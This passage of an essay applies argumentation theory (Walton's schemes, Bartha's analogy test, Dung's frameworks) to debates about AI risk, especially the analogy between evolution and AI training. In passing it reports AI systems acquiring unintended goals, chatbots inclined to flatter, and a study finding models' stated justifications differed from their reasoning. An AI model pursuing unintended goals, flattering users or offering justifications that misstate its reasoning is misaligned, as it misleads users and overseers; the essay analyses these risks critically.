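In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen applied this reasoning to limits on what AI systems may say. He argued that once a system for blocking even the worst content exists, government agencies and pressure groups will demand ever wider restrictions, until AI suppresses whatever speech they dislike. Citing the history of social media, he called the slope inevitable, not a fallacy.

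He describes the first restriction, the growing demands and the final outcome, but the argument also depends on AI companies or legislators continuing to give in. This is its weakest step, because groups often demand restrictions they do not get. The history of social media gives this step some support, though a critic could ask about cases where companies refused or later relaxed their rules. The argument is a reasonable warning about political pressure, but it does not justify the word "inevitable", since each step in the scheme is only meant to be plausible.

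### What justifies a scheme?

A common way of arguing is not necessarily a good one. In *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning*, Blair (1998) criticized Walton's book of about thirty schemes for explaining neither where the schemes came from nor what gave them their force. Walton's scheme for arguments from signs, for example, covers both inferring a bear from its tracks and inferring that a man is worried because he is biting his nails. Only a bear could have left the tracks, but people bite their nails for many reasons besides worry. Blair wanted to know the principle for grouping these cases together, though he did not think the grouping was wrong.

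Blair suggested a justification for presumptive schemes in general. Suppose someone accepts the premises, agrees that the scheme is a good one and can point to no exception, but still rejects the conclusion. That person must believe in an exception for which there is no evidence, and so treats the less plausible view as the more plausible one. Blair also thought Walton made presumptions sound too tentative. For example, if a specialist with no reason to mislead anyone has examined a patient's knee and prescribes a standard painkiller, and the patient has no condition that would make the drug unsafe, the presumption in favour of taking it is extremely strong.

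This explains why it is reasonable to follow a good scheme, but not which schemes are good. Blair thought each scheme needed its own justification. In his view, we can rely on experts because they know things about their field, and what someone knows must be true. If he is right, appeals to experts about superintelligence have a problem that better credentials cannot solve. Experts know a lot about current systems, but it is unclear whether anyone *knows* how a superintelligence would behave. To the extent that nobody does, the survey's respondents are offering informed guesses.

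Walton and Sartor (2013) later justified schemes as a way to help people with limited time and information reach true beliefs and make good choices. This sensible standard means that judging a scheme depends partly on experience, and people have plenty of experience with medical experts but none with predictions about superintelligence.

Pinto objected that a scheme cannot be a standard of good argument, because some arguments that fit it create no presumption in favor of their conclusions. Godden and Walton replied that valid forms have the same problem, since a valid argument can have false premises. The comparison is imperfect, because an argument that fits a scheme, unlike a valid one, may have true premises and still give no support to its conclusion. Godden and Walton claimed only that arguments that fit a scheme can normally establish a presumption.

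Lumer makes a more basic criticism. He agrees that critical questions are useful reminders of where to look for mistakes, but denies that asking and answering them can make an argument good. People can judge the arguments in a book whose author is dead and can't answer questions, and an argument is no better when its audience is too gullible to question it. He illustrates the problem with a simpler scheme, which concludes that a claim is true because someone in a position to know says so. Two of its three questions ask whether the premises are true, and the third asks whether the source is honest. If we add honesty as a premise, no other questions remain, but the conclusion is still uncertain because an honest source can forget or make a mistake. Something else must explain how strongly the premises support the conclusion, and Lumer thinks that for arguments like this one, probability theory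 does.

Lumer is right that a gullible audience doesn't make an argument better. A podcast guest's argument is no better because the host forgot to ask an obvious question. Godden and Walton avoid the worst of this problem by requiring that the critical questions could be answered if someone asked them, but then an argument's quality depends on whether good answers exist, not on how a conversation goes. This standard is also more useful for published arguments about AI, since readers can rarely question the authors.

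### Which questions, and how many?

Blair asked how anyone could tell that a list of critical questions was complete. He held that the questions come from conditions that tend to defeat arguments of that type. Godden and Walton accept this and conclude that no list is complete, because an argument that passes every question may still have some less typical fault. They propose treating the conclusion as provisional until the discussion closes, and only then weighing all the evidence.

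Unlike a court case, the debate about AI never has to close. But decisions about whether to release a model have deadlines, so the people responsible must judge when they have asked enough critical questions. Lists of questions based on past mistakes are also least dependable in new situations. For example, a list drawn from ordinary arguments about technology would not include Yampolskiy's objection to LeCun that the first failure might leave nobody to learn from it.

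Different schemes can fit the same argument, and the choice affects which questions come up. The evolution argument fits at least three:

- **Argument from example.** Humans illustrate a general rule about minds shaped by selection. A critic would ask whether humans are a typical case.
- **Argument from cause to effect.** Training that rewards results causes unwanted goals. A critic would ask whether anything could interfere, such as developers finding and correcting those goals.
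- **Argument from analogy.** Training resembles natural selection, so it will have a similar result. A critic would ask about differences between the two.

Godden and Walton treat the choice of scheme as a hypothesis about what the speaker means, which readers should check against the text and drop if the speaker would reject part of it. This helps when an author has one type of argument in mind, but Yudkowsky and Soares seem to use three, since they describe a mechanism, illustrate it with humans and compare it with training. A fair critic would then ask the critical questions for all three. Using only one list of questions could make the argument look stronger or weaker than it is, depending on whether that list includes the argument's most serious problem.

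The evolution argument does not clearly pass or fail these questions. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer the question about interference with their claim that some flaws are hard to find or repair. Their answer to the question about typical cases is weaker, because most of the support comes from a single species. The argument gives some reason to expect unwanted goals, but we should not treat its conclusion as a presumption until someone shows that humans are a reasonable guide to AI.

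Walton's method is least clear about answers that are neither satisfactory nor worthless. Godden and Walton say that the questioner has to show what is wrong with an answer, but they don't say how much a partial answer should count. The lists of critical questions have no explicit rules for unanswered objections, as formal models of argument do, and they can't express partial support, as probabilities can.

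### Do people and language models apply schemes consistently?

If two readers match an argument to different schemes, they will ask different questions about it. In *Annotating Argument Schemes* (2021), Visser, Lawrence and colleagues, including Walton, tested how often this happens. Trained annotators labelled arguments from a televised 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, using a key that narrowed down the options step by step. Their agreement on Walton's schemes was about 0.7.

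This is considerably higher than the 0.48 that Habernal and Gurevych found for Toulmin's parts on a similar scale. However, their annotators also had to find the parts in the text, whereas an earlier project had already identified the arguments in the debate. The debate result suggests that trained people with a good key can usually agree on a scheme. It does not show that ordinary readers would agree on the schemes in a long essay on AI, where one argument may draw on several.

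Coming up with the questions is a separate skill. In 2025, a workshop on argument mining, the automatic analysis of arguments, held a competition in which language models had to write three useful critical questions about each of a set of short passages from political debates. A question counted as useful if it could challenge one of the arguments in the passage. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, in which one model proposed questions and another chose the best three. The entry scored 67.6%, or about 69 useful questions out of 102, after human evaluators checked the questions that the automatic scoring could not assess.

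The team also tested whether giving the models the schemes helped. By the automatic scoring, 57.7% of the questions were useful without schemes and 56.5% with all the relevant ones. When the system combined questions written with and without schemes, the figure rose to 62.4%. Some of this gain may come from having twice as many questions to choose from. Still, the best results seem to have come from using Walton's lists as a source of ideas while also looking beyond them, which is how Lumer thinks people should use them.

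Choosing the questions was harder than writing them. In another test, the second model's choices were useful 59.3% of the time, compared with 55.9% for random selection. Perfect choices from the same candidates would have been useful 93.5% of the time. The models in this study are far weaker than today's, so current systems would probably do better. The competition did not test whether a set of questions included the most important objection, or whether anyone could answer that objection.

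*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) used a version of Walton's method to test nine language models on 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly correct solution. The study did not concern AI risk, but it is a rare large test of the whole procedure.

Each model first gave a verdict on a dilemma. The researchers separated the reasoning it produced before the verdict from the justification it then gave the user, and tested both. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main scheme in each text and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma. The original model then answered them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 independently judged whether the answers fully met, partly met or failed to meet Govier's three criteria. They scored each answer separately and then the defence as a whole.

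The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed on any count in 89.6% of 3,389 comparisons, and people settled the other 352. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because only about 18% of the scored defences failed. Two judges who each failed 18% of them at random would agree about 70% of the time. Most of the disagreement was about Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's Llama 3.3, which also accounted for about two-thirds of all failures. The judges disagreed on 29% and 30% of these models' defences, but on less than 5% of every other model's.

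The models almost never gave irrelevant answers, and what they said was usually acceptable. Most failures occurred because the defence lacked good grounds or, as a whole, did not deal adequately with the questions. GPT-5.4 failed at least one criterion in 1% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 55%. Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but contained more words like "might" and "perhaps". Few models contradicted themselves. More often, they responded to a critical question by weakening their original claim.

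Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring cannot distinguish evasion from a sensible concession. This is a serious limitation for using the procedure on arguments about AI. If someone says that training will produce unwanted goals, hears a good objection and retreats to saying that it might, they have failed to defend the original claim but have responded well. A procedure that rewards standing firm could favour the most stubborn speakers on both sides.

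For the eight models whose reasoning the researchers could examine, the main scheme differed between the reasoning and the justification in about 20% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications. A critic who saw only the justification would therefore often question a different type of argument from the one the model had used to reach its verdict. How often this happened is uncertain, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone assigned the schemes and the study did not measure whether a second judge would have chosen the same ones. If the judge chose inconsistently between two plausible schemes, it would have recorded some changes even for perfectly consistent models.

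## Judging arguments from analogy

The evolution argument fits several of Walton's schemes, but most of its critics treat it as an argument from analogy and respond by listing differences between evolution and AI training. Whether a difference matters depends on how the analogy is supposed to work and how much it is supposed to show.

### The form and Walton's questions

An argument from analogy starts from a source case, which people already know something about, and draws a conclusion about a target case. For example, in 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds with a chemical structure similar to morphine's. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed the drug might share morphine's narcotic effects, and later tests on animals and people showed that it was an effective painkiller.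 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses this example and gives the general form as follows.

1. The source is similar to the target in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. So the target also has that feature, or one like it.

Here morphine is the source and meperidine is the target. The shared features are the chemical structure and the curled tails, and the projected feature is pain relief. The evolution argument has the same parts.

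| | Source: natural selection | Target: AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | Favours whatever traits raise fitness | Strengthens whatever internal workings raise the score |
| Known difference | Nobody examined or corrected the results | Developers test and correct their systems |
| Projected feature | Humans do not pursue fitness | AIs will not pursue what their developers trained them for |

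Walton (2014), in *Argumentation Schemes for Argument from Analogy*, attaches three critical questions to this kind of argument:

- Do the two cases differ in ways that undermine the similarity?
- Is the conclusion right in the source case?
- Does another similar case point to a different conclusion?

The second question looks easy to answer for the evolution argument, but some critics dispute even its claim about humans. One suggestion is that selection gave people a flexible tendency to have more children where children are an asset, as among farmers, and fewer where they are a burden, as among foragers. If so, small modern families are less of a break with the past than contraception makes them seem. Even so, men who wanted above all to pass on their genes would be trying to donate sperm, and most are not.

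The third question is whether there is a counter-analogy. Walton words it as a search for another case that resembles the source, but his diagram shows one that resembles the target, which is a more serious threat to the argument. Dog breeding is an obvious candidate, since breeders also select for results and have produced animals that are mostly friendly to people. A defender of the evolution argument replied in an online discussion that breeding lacks the last part of the human case, in which a species with few options gains a great many. Dogs have never gained the power to remake their surroundings, as humans have.

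Walton's questions prompt people to look for differences and rival cases, but they do not explain which ones count.

### Bartha's test

The simplest way to judge an analogy is to count similarities. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the probability that they agree in any further property is 0.9. But there is no settled way to count properties, and the person making the argument usually chooses which properties to compare.

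A closer match between two cases can make an argument from analogy weaker. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago and resembled Antarctica less than it does today. But because cold hinders life, the case for life on ancient Mars is stronger than the case for life there now.

The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a stricter test in 2010, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The arguer must first state how the shared features are connected with the projected feature in the source. This connection, which Bartha calls the prior association, determines which features are critical. The arguer must then check that no critical feature is known to be missing from the target.

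One of his examples is from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, but only the differences that affect the proof matter. A fixed perimeter fixes the sum of a rectangle's length and width, and two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. For a box with edges x, y and z, a fixed surface area fixes the sum of xy, yz and zx. The product of these three is (xyz)², the square of the volume, and three positive numbers with a fixed sum also have the largest product when they are equal. The critical feature of the proof therefore holds for boxes too, and the conjecture is true.

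*Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) describes John Norton's view that no general test is possible, because each analogy depends on some local fact that no general schema can replace. Galileo inferred that the moon has mountains from points of light ahead of the advancing sunlight, and his inference depended on the fact that light and shadow work the same way there as on earth. Norton's view explains Galileo's success but is little help with AI, because people disagree about whether selection and training follow a common pattern. Bartha's test at least requires them to say what the pattern is.

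For the evolution argument, the connection in the source has about four links, drawn from Yudkowsky and Soares's account of squirrels, sugar and contraception.

1. Selection acted on what organisms did, whatever their motives.
2. Simple urges that went along with fitness could evolve long before any brain could understand fitness.
3. Humans later gained new options, such as contraception, that satisfied the urges without raising fitness.
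4. Nothing corrected the mismatch.

The first link has a clear counterpart in AI, because training mostly scores what a system does. The third also has one if AI becomes much more powerful, because a chatbot that could run its own technology would have many new ways to get whatever it wanted. The defender who objected to the dog comparison added that developers cannot properly test how a system would behave with such power, just as nobody could find out how a person would behave as emperor of the galaxy by asking them to pretend.

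The second link is much less secure. A language model learns from a huge amount of human writing before its developers train it to behave in particular ways, so it may already have a usable concept of helpfulness when that training starts. Training might then reach the intended goal as easily as a crude substitute. But Bartha's test rules out an analogy only if a critical feature is *known* to be missing, and having a concept of helpfulness does not guarantee that training will make helpfulness the system's goal.

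The argument needs the fourth link if its conclusion is about the systems that developers eventually release. Developers try to correct unwanted goals, so the argument must give a separate reason to think they will fail. If the conclusion is about what training produces when nobody intervenes, the argument passes without the link.

### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, has attacked the analogy in more detail than most. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) responded to the prediction that AI's abilities will leap ahead suddenly, as humanity's did. Pope pointed out that the animals of one generation together take billions of steps of learning, but what they learn is lost when they die. Selection passes on only a slight change in the balance of traits. He thought the leap in human abilities happened for reasons specific to evolution.

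He has made a related point about goals. Each person learns throughout life, from rewards and from mistaken expectations, so ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs. People often describe them instead as a single system that evolution trained in the ancestral environment and that misbehaved once released into the modern one. On this view, evolution shows that two fresh copies of a system turn out differently when trained on different experiences, not that a trained system changes its behaviour when conditions change.

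This is a good objection to treating a person as a finished AI model, but it is weaker against the example of sugar. Although a child born today learns to like particular brands of sweets, the pleasure in sweetness itself is inherited. Selection produced that pleasure in an environment without sucralose, and it carried over into the present one.

Someone who accepts Pope's point can match up the two cases differently, comparing evolution to the programmers and a human lifetime to the training run. Inborn drives then correspond to the rewards that programmers choose. A drive to explore one's surroundings made sense on the savannah, but it now leads people to explore video-game worlds without leaving the house. Similarly, designers may fail to foresee what their rewards will encourage. This version avoids the objection about separate runs, but it supports a different conclusion. Programmers,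 unlike evolution, can also revise a reward after seeing what it does.

Pope wanted people to stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI progress, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since it discards any precedent whose mechanism people understand but cannot apply directly to AI. The objection is reasonable for a large collection of precedents, which can reveal a trend even if each had its own cause. It is less convincing for a single precedent, because if the cause of the only known case is absent from AI training, little is left to support the prediction.

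A comment on the *Response* shows how the cause could be absent. Suppose that AI agents do what their training rewards, with no surprises. (The commenter thought this was false, but closer to the truth than most readers of the forum believed.) Developers would then have little to fear from unexpected goals, but ancestral and modern humans would still behave very differently, because they learned from different experiences. That difference is therefore poor evidence that training has surprising results.

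### MacAskill's differences and a narrower reading

MacAskill's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists several differences between evolution and AI training. The most basic is that developers will be trying to produce AI that pursues its intended goals in unfamiliar environments, whereas evolution had no such aim for creatures and fitness. Developers can watch a system in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour. They can shape an individual mind in fine detail instead of choosing among random genetic variations, and tools give them a limited view of what is happening inside it. They can also train against a general desire to gain power or replicate, which evolution strongly selected for.

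The forum reader who thought MacAskill had left out some of the book's premises replied that these differences are irrelevant to the analogy's purpose. On this reading, the comparison concerns a single training run, in which gradient descent adjusts the system and nobody examines the results or intervenes. It is meant to show only that the relationship between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. This is enough to conclude that fools should not attempt the job, but concluding that nobody should attempt it with current knowledge also requires the book's further premises about flaws that are hard to find or repair.

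MacAskill's differences then become objections to those further premises. Developers can test a system in many environments and look inside it to find unwanted goals, and they can use finer shaping and training against a desire for power to remove them. Evolution is no evidence about how well these methods will work, because nobody was looking for unwanted goals in our ancestors.

MacAskill's defender in the discussion thought that few readers would take the book this way, and that an argument about such a narrow kind of training needs an account of what happens when developers do examine and adjust the results. Neither the defender nor the reader remembered the book giving that account. The reader thought a popular book could do without it, because anyone who accepts that flaws are hard to find and repair can work out the rest. But by the reader's own account, the chapter gives only a few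 brief examples to show that flaws are hard to find, and no support for the claim that they are hard to repair.

On the narrower reading, the analogy is easier to defend but supports a weaker conclusion. Someone who finds the comparison with evolution entirely convincing could still expect developers to succeed.

### Possible, plausible or nearly certain

MacAskill called the analogy fine for making the point that training does not automatically produce the intended behaviour in new conditions, but bad for conveying how difficult the problem is. His critic also thought that the analogy was not enough by itself to support the book's conclusion. Much of their disagreement was about what Yudkowsky and Soares had used it for.

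If the conclusion is only that selecting for an outcome *can* produce minds that want something else, one clear case is enough to support it. Humans are such a case, and none of the differences MacAskill describes between evolution and AI training changes that. The CoinRun experiment shows the same thing in an AI, so the analogy is hardly needed.

A claim that AIs may well end up with unwanted goals needs more support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of "plausible". A plausible claim may have some degree of probability, or it may have passed a first screening and deserve investigation. Bartha's test is designed to show only the second. In 1785 Thomas Reid listed similarities between the earth and other planets and thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they too were inhabited. Susan Stebbing found his argument suggestive because its conclusion was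 modest. Mill dismissed it because people knew so little about what else might be relevant. Both reactions make sense, since the similarities justified looking for life on other planets but not expecting to find it.

The evolution argument does at least as well as Reid's, because it describes a mechanism and parts of that mechanism clearly exist in AI training. But step 4 is the claim that training will *probably* produce AIs with unwanted goals, and passing the first screening doesn't show that this is probable. Showing that would require some idea of how often the mechanism operates in systems that already understand the intended goal, and human history contains no such systems.

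No analogy with evolution can justify the book's phrase "vanishingly unlikely". When nobody can estimate the effect of a known difference between evolution and AI, we can still take a possibility seriously, but we cannot be nearly certain of it. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show, with evidence from AI, that testing, correction and prior understanding will all fail to help.

### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

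In 2024 a critic on an online forum collected ten comparisons used in discussions of AI risk and argued that the debate should mostly avoid them. Stuart Russell had compared advanced AI to a superior alien species coming to be our slaves, Geoffrey Hinton to nuclear weapons, and Joe Carlsmith to an engineered virus. The critic thought such comparisons establish almost nothing about how real AIs will behave but give listeners the impression that somebody has a detailed model.

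The main complaint was that analogies were chosen selectively. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult. The critic accepted that the chimpanzee shows a well-raised creature might turn dangerous, but saw no reason to think it a better guide to AI than a golden retriever.

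Bartha's test is more useful than either animal analogy. A hand-raised chimpanzee is dangerous because its upbringing leaves its inherited drives largely intact, whereas a golden retriever is safe because generations of breeders changed the drives themselves. Which analogy fits an AI better therefore depends on whether training changes the AI's drives or only how it behaves while it is weak. Cotra and her critic could investigate that question without mentioning animals.

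The critic did not object to using analogies to explain an idea, but thought they were weak evidence until someone gathered all the relevant examples, including the inconvenient ones, and worked out how often the outcome occurred. Such a collection is called a reference class, and the frequency of the outcome within it is the base rate.

This would prevent the crudest kind of selection, but people can also be selective about the class. For the evolution argument, it could be any of these:

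- **Species shaped by natural selection.** None is known to pursue genetic fitness as such, so the base rate of unwanted goals is close to 100%, though almost none of these species could have understood fitness.
- **Animals that people have bred for their temperament.** Most turned out roughly as the breeders wanted, so the rate is much lower.
- **AI systems trained by gradient descent.** These include the CoinRun agent, which ran to the wrong place, and chatbots that are usually helpful but inclined to flatter. The rate depends on how large a flaw has to be before it counts.

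Hempel's problem arises again here, because a future AI resembles members of all three classes, and each class leads to a different answer. One participant in a related discussion called this "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own. The participant's rule of thumb was that a reference class is good to the extent that it is uncontroversial, and that people who start exchanging classes in this way are back to trading analogies. By that standard, the evolution argument has no good reference class yet.

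The critic's alternative was that AIs would be helpful and closely integrated into society, which the critic described as a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Another commenter objected that this was still reasoning by analogy, only less direct. The systems in question do not exist yet, and extending a trend assumes that future systems will resemble present ones in the ways that matter. In Bartha's terms, today's chatbots are the source and superintelligence is the target. This source has the advantage of being unusually close to the target, and researchers can experiment on it, but the analogy still has to pass the same test as the others. If current systems behave well partly because they are too weak to gain anything by behaving badly, a critical feature will disappear as they improve.

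A third commenter suggested presenting every analogy with a plausible rival and explaining why the first is better. This takes less work than assembling a reference class, and it would have raised the golden retriever comparison at the start of the conversation.

### When "AI is different" is a good answer

People who are worried about AI often have to answer precedents themselves. Earlier technologies did not end the world, and earlier predictions of doom were wrong. They usually answer that AI is different. A 2026 essay on the same forum argued that this answer can be used to dismiss any precedent. A superintelligence lies outside every historical sample, and one can always imagine it intelligent enough to overcome any obstacle to catastrophe. Because nobody has specified the system in detail, it can differ from the precedent in whichever respect the argument requires. Evidence from current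 AI does not count against the claim either, since the claim is about something far more capable.

The essay added that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists about how much the internet contributed to growth, even though they have the records. Predicting the effects of an unprecedented system from first principles should be even harder. This is a good reason for modest confidence, but it applies equally to predictions that everything will be fine.

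A commenter replied that history cannot settle some questions. Electricity, television and the internet did not automate all mental work, but that is weak evidence about whether AI will, because AI has a much clearer way of doing so. The reply is convincing because it identifies what the earlier technologies lacked.

The same requirement separates legitimate uses of "AI is different" from evasive ones. A precedent supports a prediction through some connection between its features and its outcome, so anyone who rejects the precedent should say which part of that connection will be missing. Yampolskiy does this when he answers LeCun that nobody could learn from a failure that nobody survives. LeCun could respond that smaller failures will come first, and the two could then investigate whether that is likely. They could not investigate the claim that "a superintelligence would find a way round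 any safeguard" in the same way unless it came with a reason why a particular kind of safeguard would fail.

It also helps to say in advance what evidence would count against a claimed difference. Someone who holds that good behaviour in weak systems is no guide to behaviour in strong ones should be able to say how they expect behaviour to change as systems improve, and be less confident if it doesn't change that way.

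The standard also has to apply to precedents that favour the arguer's own conclusion. A pessimist who sets aside the history of technology because superintelligence is unprecedented needs to explain why the history of human evolution is still relevant. Yudkowsky and Soares can point to the mechanism, but then they have to accept that objections to the mechanism are relevant. MacAskill also argues that AI is different, in his case from evolution, and his argument is legitimate because each item on his list is something developers can do that evolution could not.

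### Waller's deductive reading

Some philosophers think that part of the difficulty comes from treating all analogies alike. Waller, in *Classifying and Analyzing Analogies*, divides them into figurative analogies, which only illustrate, inductive arguments, which predict, and deductive ones, which appeal to consistency. The deductive kind is common in law and ethics and has this form:

1. We agree about case *a*.
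2. The most plausible reason for our view of *a* is principle C.
3. C implies *b*.
4. So consistency requires us to accept *b*.

Waller's main example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion. In it, someone kidnaps you and connects your kidneys to a sick violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself. If you may disconnect yourself because you never took on any obligation to keep him alive, the same principle allows a woman pregnant from rape to end the pregnancy.

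The evolution argument is inductive by Waller's classification. In his example, Alice shares Barbara's taste in films and food and predicts that Barbara will like Alice's favourite novelist. If Barbara hates the novels, Alice is surprised, but Barbara has not contradicted herself. Similarly, someone could accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about humans and then meet an AI with exactly the intended goals, without having made a mistake in logic.

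Adding a general rule about minds shaped by selection would make the argument valid, but the conclusion would then no longer depend on the human case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to avoid this, proposed by Todd Davies and Stuart Russell. Suppose that a used car's value depends entirely on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. Two cars that match on all of these must have the same value, so an argument from the first car's value to the second's is valid, and it still needs the first car's value as a premise. A similar argument about AI would need a complete list of the factors that determine what goals a training process produces, and nobody has one. Medical researchers lack a comparable list for the effects of drugs, which is why they test drugs on animals.

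Moral arguments about AI are a better fit for Waller's reading. One reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book put the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%, and compared this to loading the whole world into a car driven by a ten-year-old. The comparison could support the conclusion that building such AI is wrong. Shecaira (2013), in *Analogical Arguments in Ethics and Law*, defends a revised form of Waller's schema, which would set the argument out like this:

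1. It is wrong to put passengers in a car with a ten-year-old at the wheel.
2. The best reason for this is that nobody may expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent.
3. So nobody may do that.
4. This principle implies that it is wrong to build AI that carries such a risk for everyone.
5. So it is wrong to build it.

Only the last step, from 3 and 4 to 5, is deductive. The step to 3 resembles an inference to the best explanation, and Shecaira thinks its strength depends on whether the principle is clear, whether it gives acceptable answers in other cases, and what would happen if everyone followed it. This is his reply to Guarini, who objected in *A Defence of Non-deductive Reconstructions of Analogical Arguments* that Waller's schema cannot account for the varying strength of analogies. Shecaira also thinks an analogy is a poor argument if it leaves out what the two cases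 have in common, because people who fail to see the resemblance can only exchange intuitions.

Bermejo-Luque (2014), in *Deduction without dogmas*, disagrees. A speaker who compares two cases has said nothing about any others, so adding a principle makes them claim more than they did. Usually several principles would fit. Thomson's argument could rest on the principle that we need not save anyone whose situation is not our fault, but that would also excuse leaving a stranger to drown. A listener might accept the comparison and draw the opposite conclusion, that people have a duty to stay connected in both cases. Bermejo-Luque adds that principles rest on intuitions too, so people who demand one will still be trading intuitions.

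She is right that a missing principle does not make an analogy bad. If two people already agree that the cases are alike in the relevant way, they don't need to state the principle. Shecaira's advice is more useful when they disagree, as the ten-year-old driver illustrates. The principle behind that case might be the one about consent, or that nobody may impose a serious risk on people *without a large enough benefit to them*. The car journey is wrong under both principles, since the passengers gain nothing from having a child drive. But an AI developer can answer only the second by saying that superintelligence could cure diseases. A developer and a protester could agree about the car, and even about the 2.6%, and not notice that they were relying on different principles until one of them tried to write theirs down.

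## Working out which arguments survive their objections

Objections to the evolution argument draw replies, and those replies draw further objections. After a few rounds, it can be hard to tell whether the argument still stands. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung found a way to calculate this in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), starting from the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best."

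In Dung's example, two people, A and B, whose countries are at war, argue about who is blocking negotiations. A blames B's government for refusing to recognise A's. B answers that A's government doesn't recognise B's either. A then calls B's government a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it. If the exchange stops there, A has won.

Dung's theory needs only a list of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. People usually draw the arguments as points and the attacks as arrows. The theory doesn't use the arguments' premises or conclusions to determine which arguments survive.

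### The grounded extension

A set S of arguments defends an argument A if every argument that attacks A is attacked by some member of S. F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends, and the grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. For a finite list of arguments, you can find it by starting with the empty set and applying F until the set stops changing. Adding arguments to a set never reduces what it defends, so the set never loses a member along the way and the process must stop.

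Take three arguments:

- A is the evolution argument.
- B is the objection that developers, unlike natural selection, test and correct what they produce.
- C is the reply that some flaws are hard to find or repair.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. The first round starts from the empty set, which defends only arguments that nothing attacks, so it gives C. The second round adds A, because C attacks A's only attacker, B. The third round changes nothing, so the grounded extension is A and C. C therefore defeats the objection, B, and reinstates the evolution argument, A.

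Now suppose someone adds D, the claim that new tools let researchers read a model's goals directly, as an attack on C.

| Round | With A, B and C | With D added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D |
| 2 | A, C | B, D |
| 3 | A, C (no change) | B, D (no change) |

B is accepted again and A is rejected, although D has nothing to do with evolution. This could never happen to a valid argument, because adding premises can't make it invalid. Every premise of A is as credible as before, and a fifth argument against D would reinstate A again.

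Whether an argument survives depends only on the objections that people have entered so far. An obscure argument that nobody has criticised survives, while a famous one is defeated even if people have answered ninety-nine of the hundred objections to it. A defeated argument may still have a true conclusion, which a separate argument, such as one based on the CoinRun experiment, could support.

Someone also has to decide which attacks succeed. MacAskill's critic thought that differences like B were irrelevant to the analogy. If the critic is right, the arrow from B to A should be deleted. Nothing then attacks A, so the evolution argument survives and the grounded extension is A, B and D. The calculation cannot determine whether the arrow should be deleted.

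Dung accepted that nobody could prove his theory correct and defended it with examples. One was the problem of arranging marriages so that no man and woman prefer each other to their spouses. He treated each possible marriage as an "argument", which another attacks if it would give one of the partners someone they like better. The stable arrangements are then the sets in which no argument attacks another and every argument outside the set is attacked by at least one member. The result is impressive, but it also shows how little the theory assumes about reasoning. Because even a marriage can count as an argument, knowing which arguments attack which isn't enough to determine what makes an objection good.

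### Two forecasts that attack each other

When attacks do not run in a circle, as with A to D, Dung's rules for accepting arguments all give the same answer. Conflicting forecasts create a circle because they attack each other. Dung illustrates this with a puzzle about Richard Nixon, who was a Republican, so presumably not a pacifist, but also a Quaker, so presumably a pacifist. Each argument attacks the other, so neither is free from attack and the grounded extension is empty.

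A more permissive rule uses preferred extensions. These are sets of arguments that contain no internal attacks, defend all their members and cannot grow without losing one of these properties. Nixon's case has two, one for each argument. Someone can accept any argument that is in at least one preferred extension, or only those that are in all of them.

The choice of rule can affect what people should do. Consider four made-up arguments:

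- **Fast:** AI is improving quickly, so it will do most office work by 2030.
- **Slow:** Offices adopt technology slowly, so AI will not do most office work until the 2040s.
- **Wait:** Nobody has given a good reason to expect AI to do most office work, so there is no need to plan for it.
- **Prepare:** Retraining takes years, so planning should start now.

Fast and Slow attack each other because their dates conflict. Both also attack Wait, which rests on the assumption that there are no reasons of the kind they give. Wait does not attack either of them, because assuming that there is no evidence is not an objection to evidence, but it does attack Prepare.

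The grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker, so the disagreement about dates leaves even the case for planning undecided. But there are two preferred extensions, Fast with Prepare and Slow with Prepare. Prepare is in both, so anyone who accepts what all the preferred extensions share will start planning without choosing a forecast. That seems the better answer here, since both forecasters expect the change that makes planning worthwhile. The grounded rule is safer when the rival arguments might both be wrong, because it does not require accepting either of them.

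### ASPIC+ and the parts of an argument

Dung's theory takes the arguments and the attacks between them as given. Modgil and Prakken, in *Abstract Rule-Based Argumentation*, describe ASPIC+, a framework for constructing them from premises and rules. Strict rules are for deductively valid steps, and defeasible rules are for steps that create only a presumption in favor of their conclusions. ASPIC+ then uses Dung's theory to determine which arguments survive their objections.

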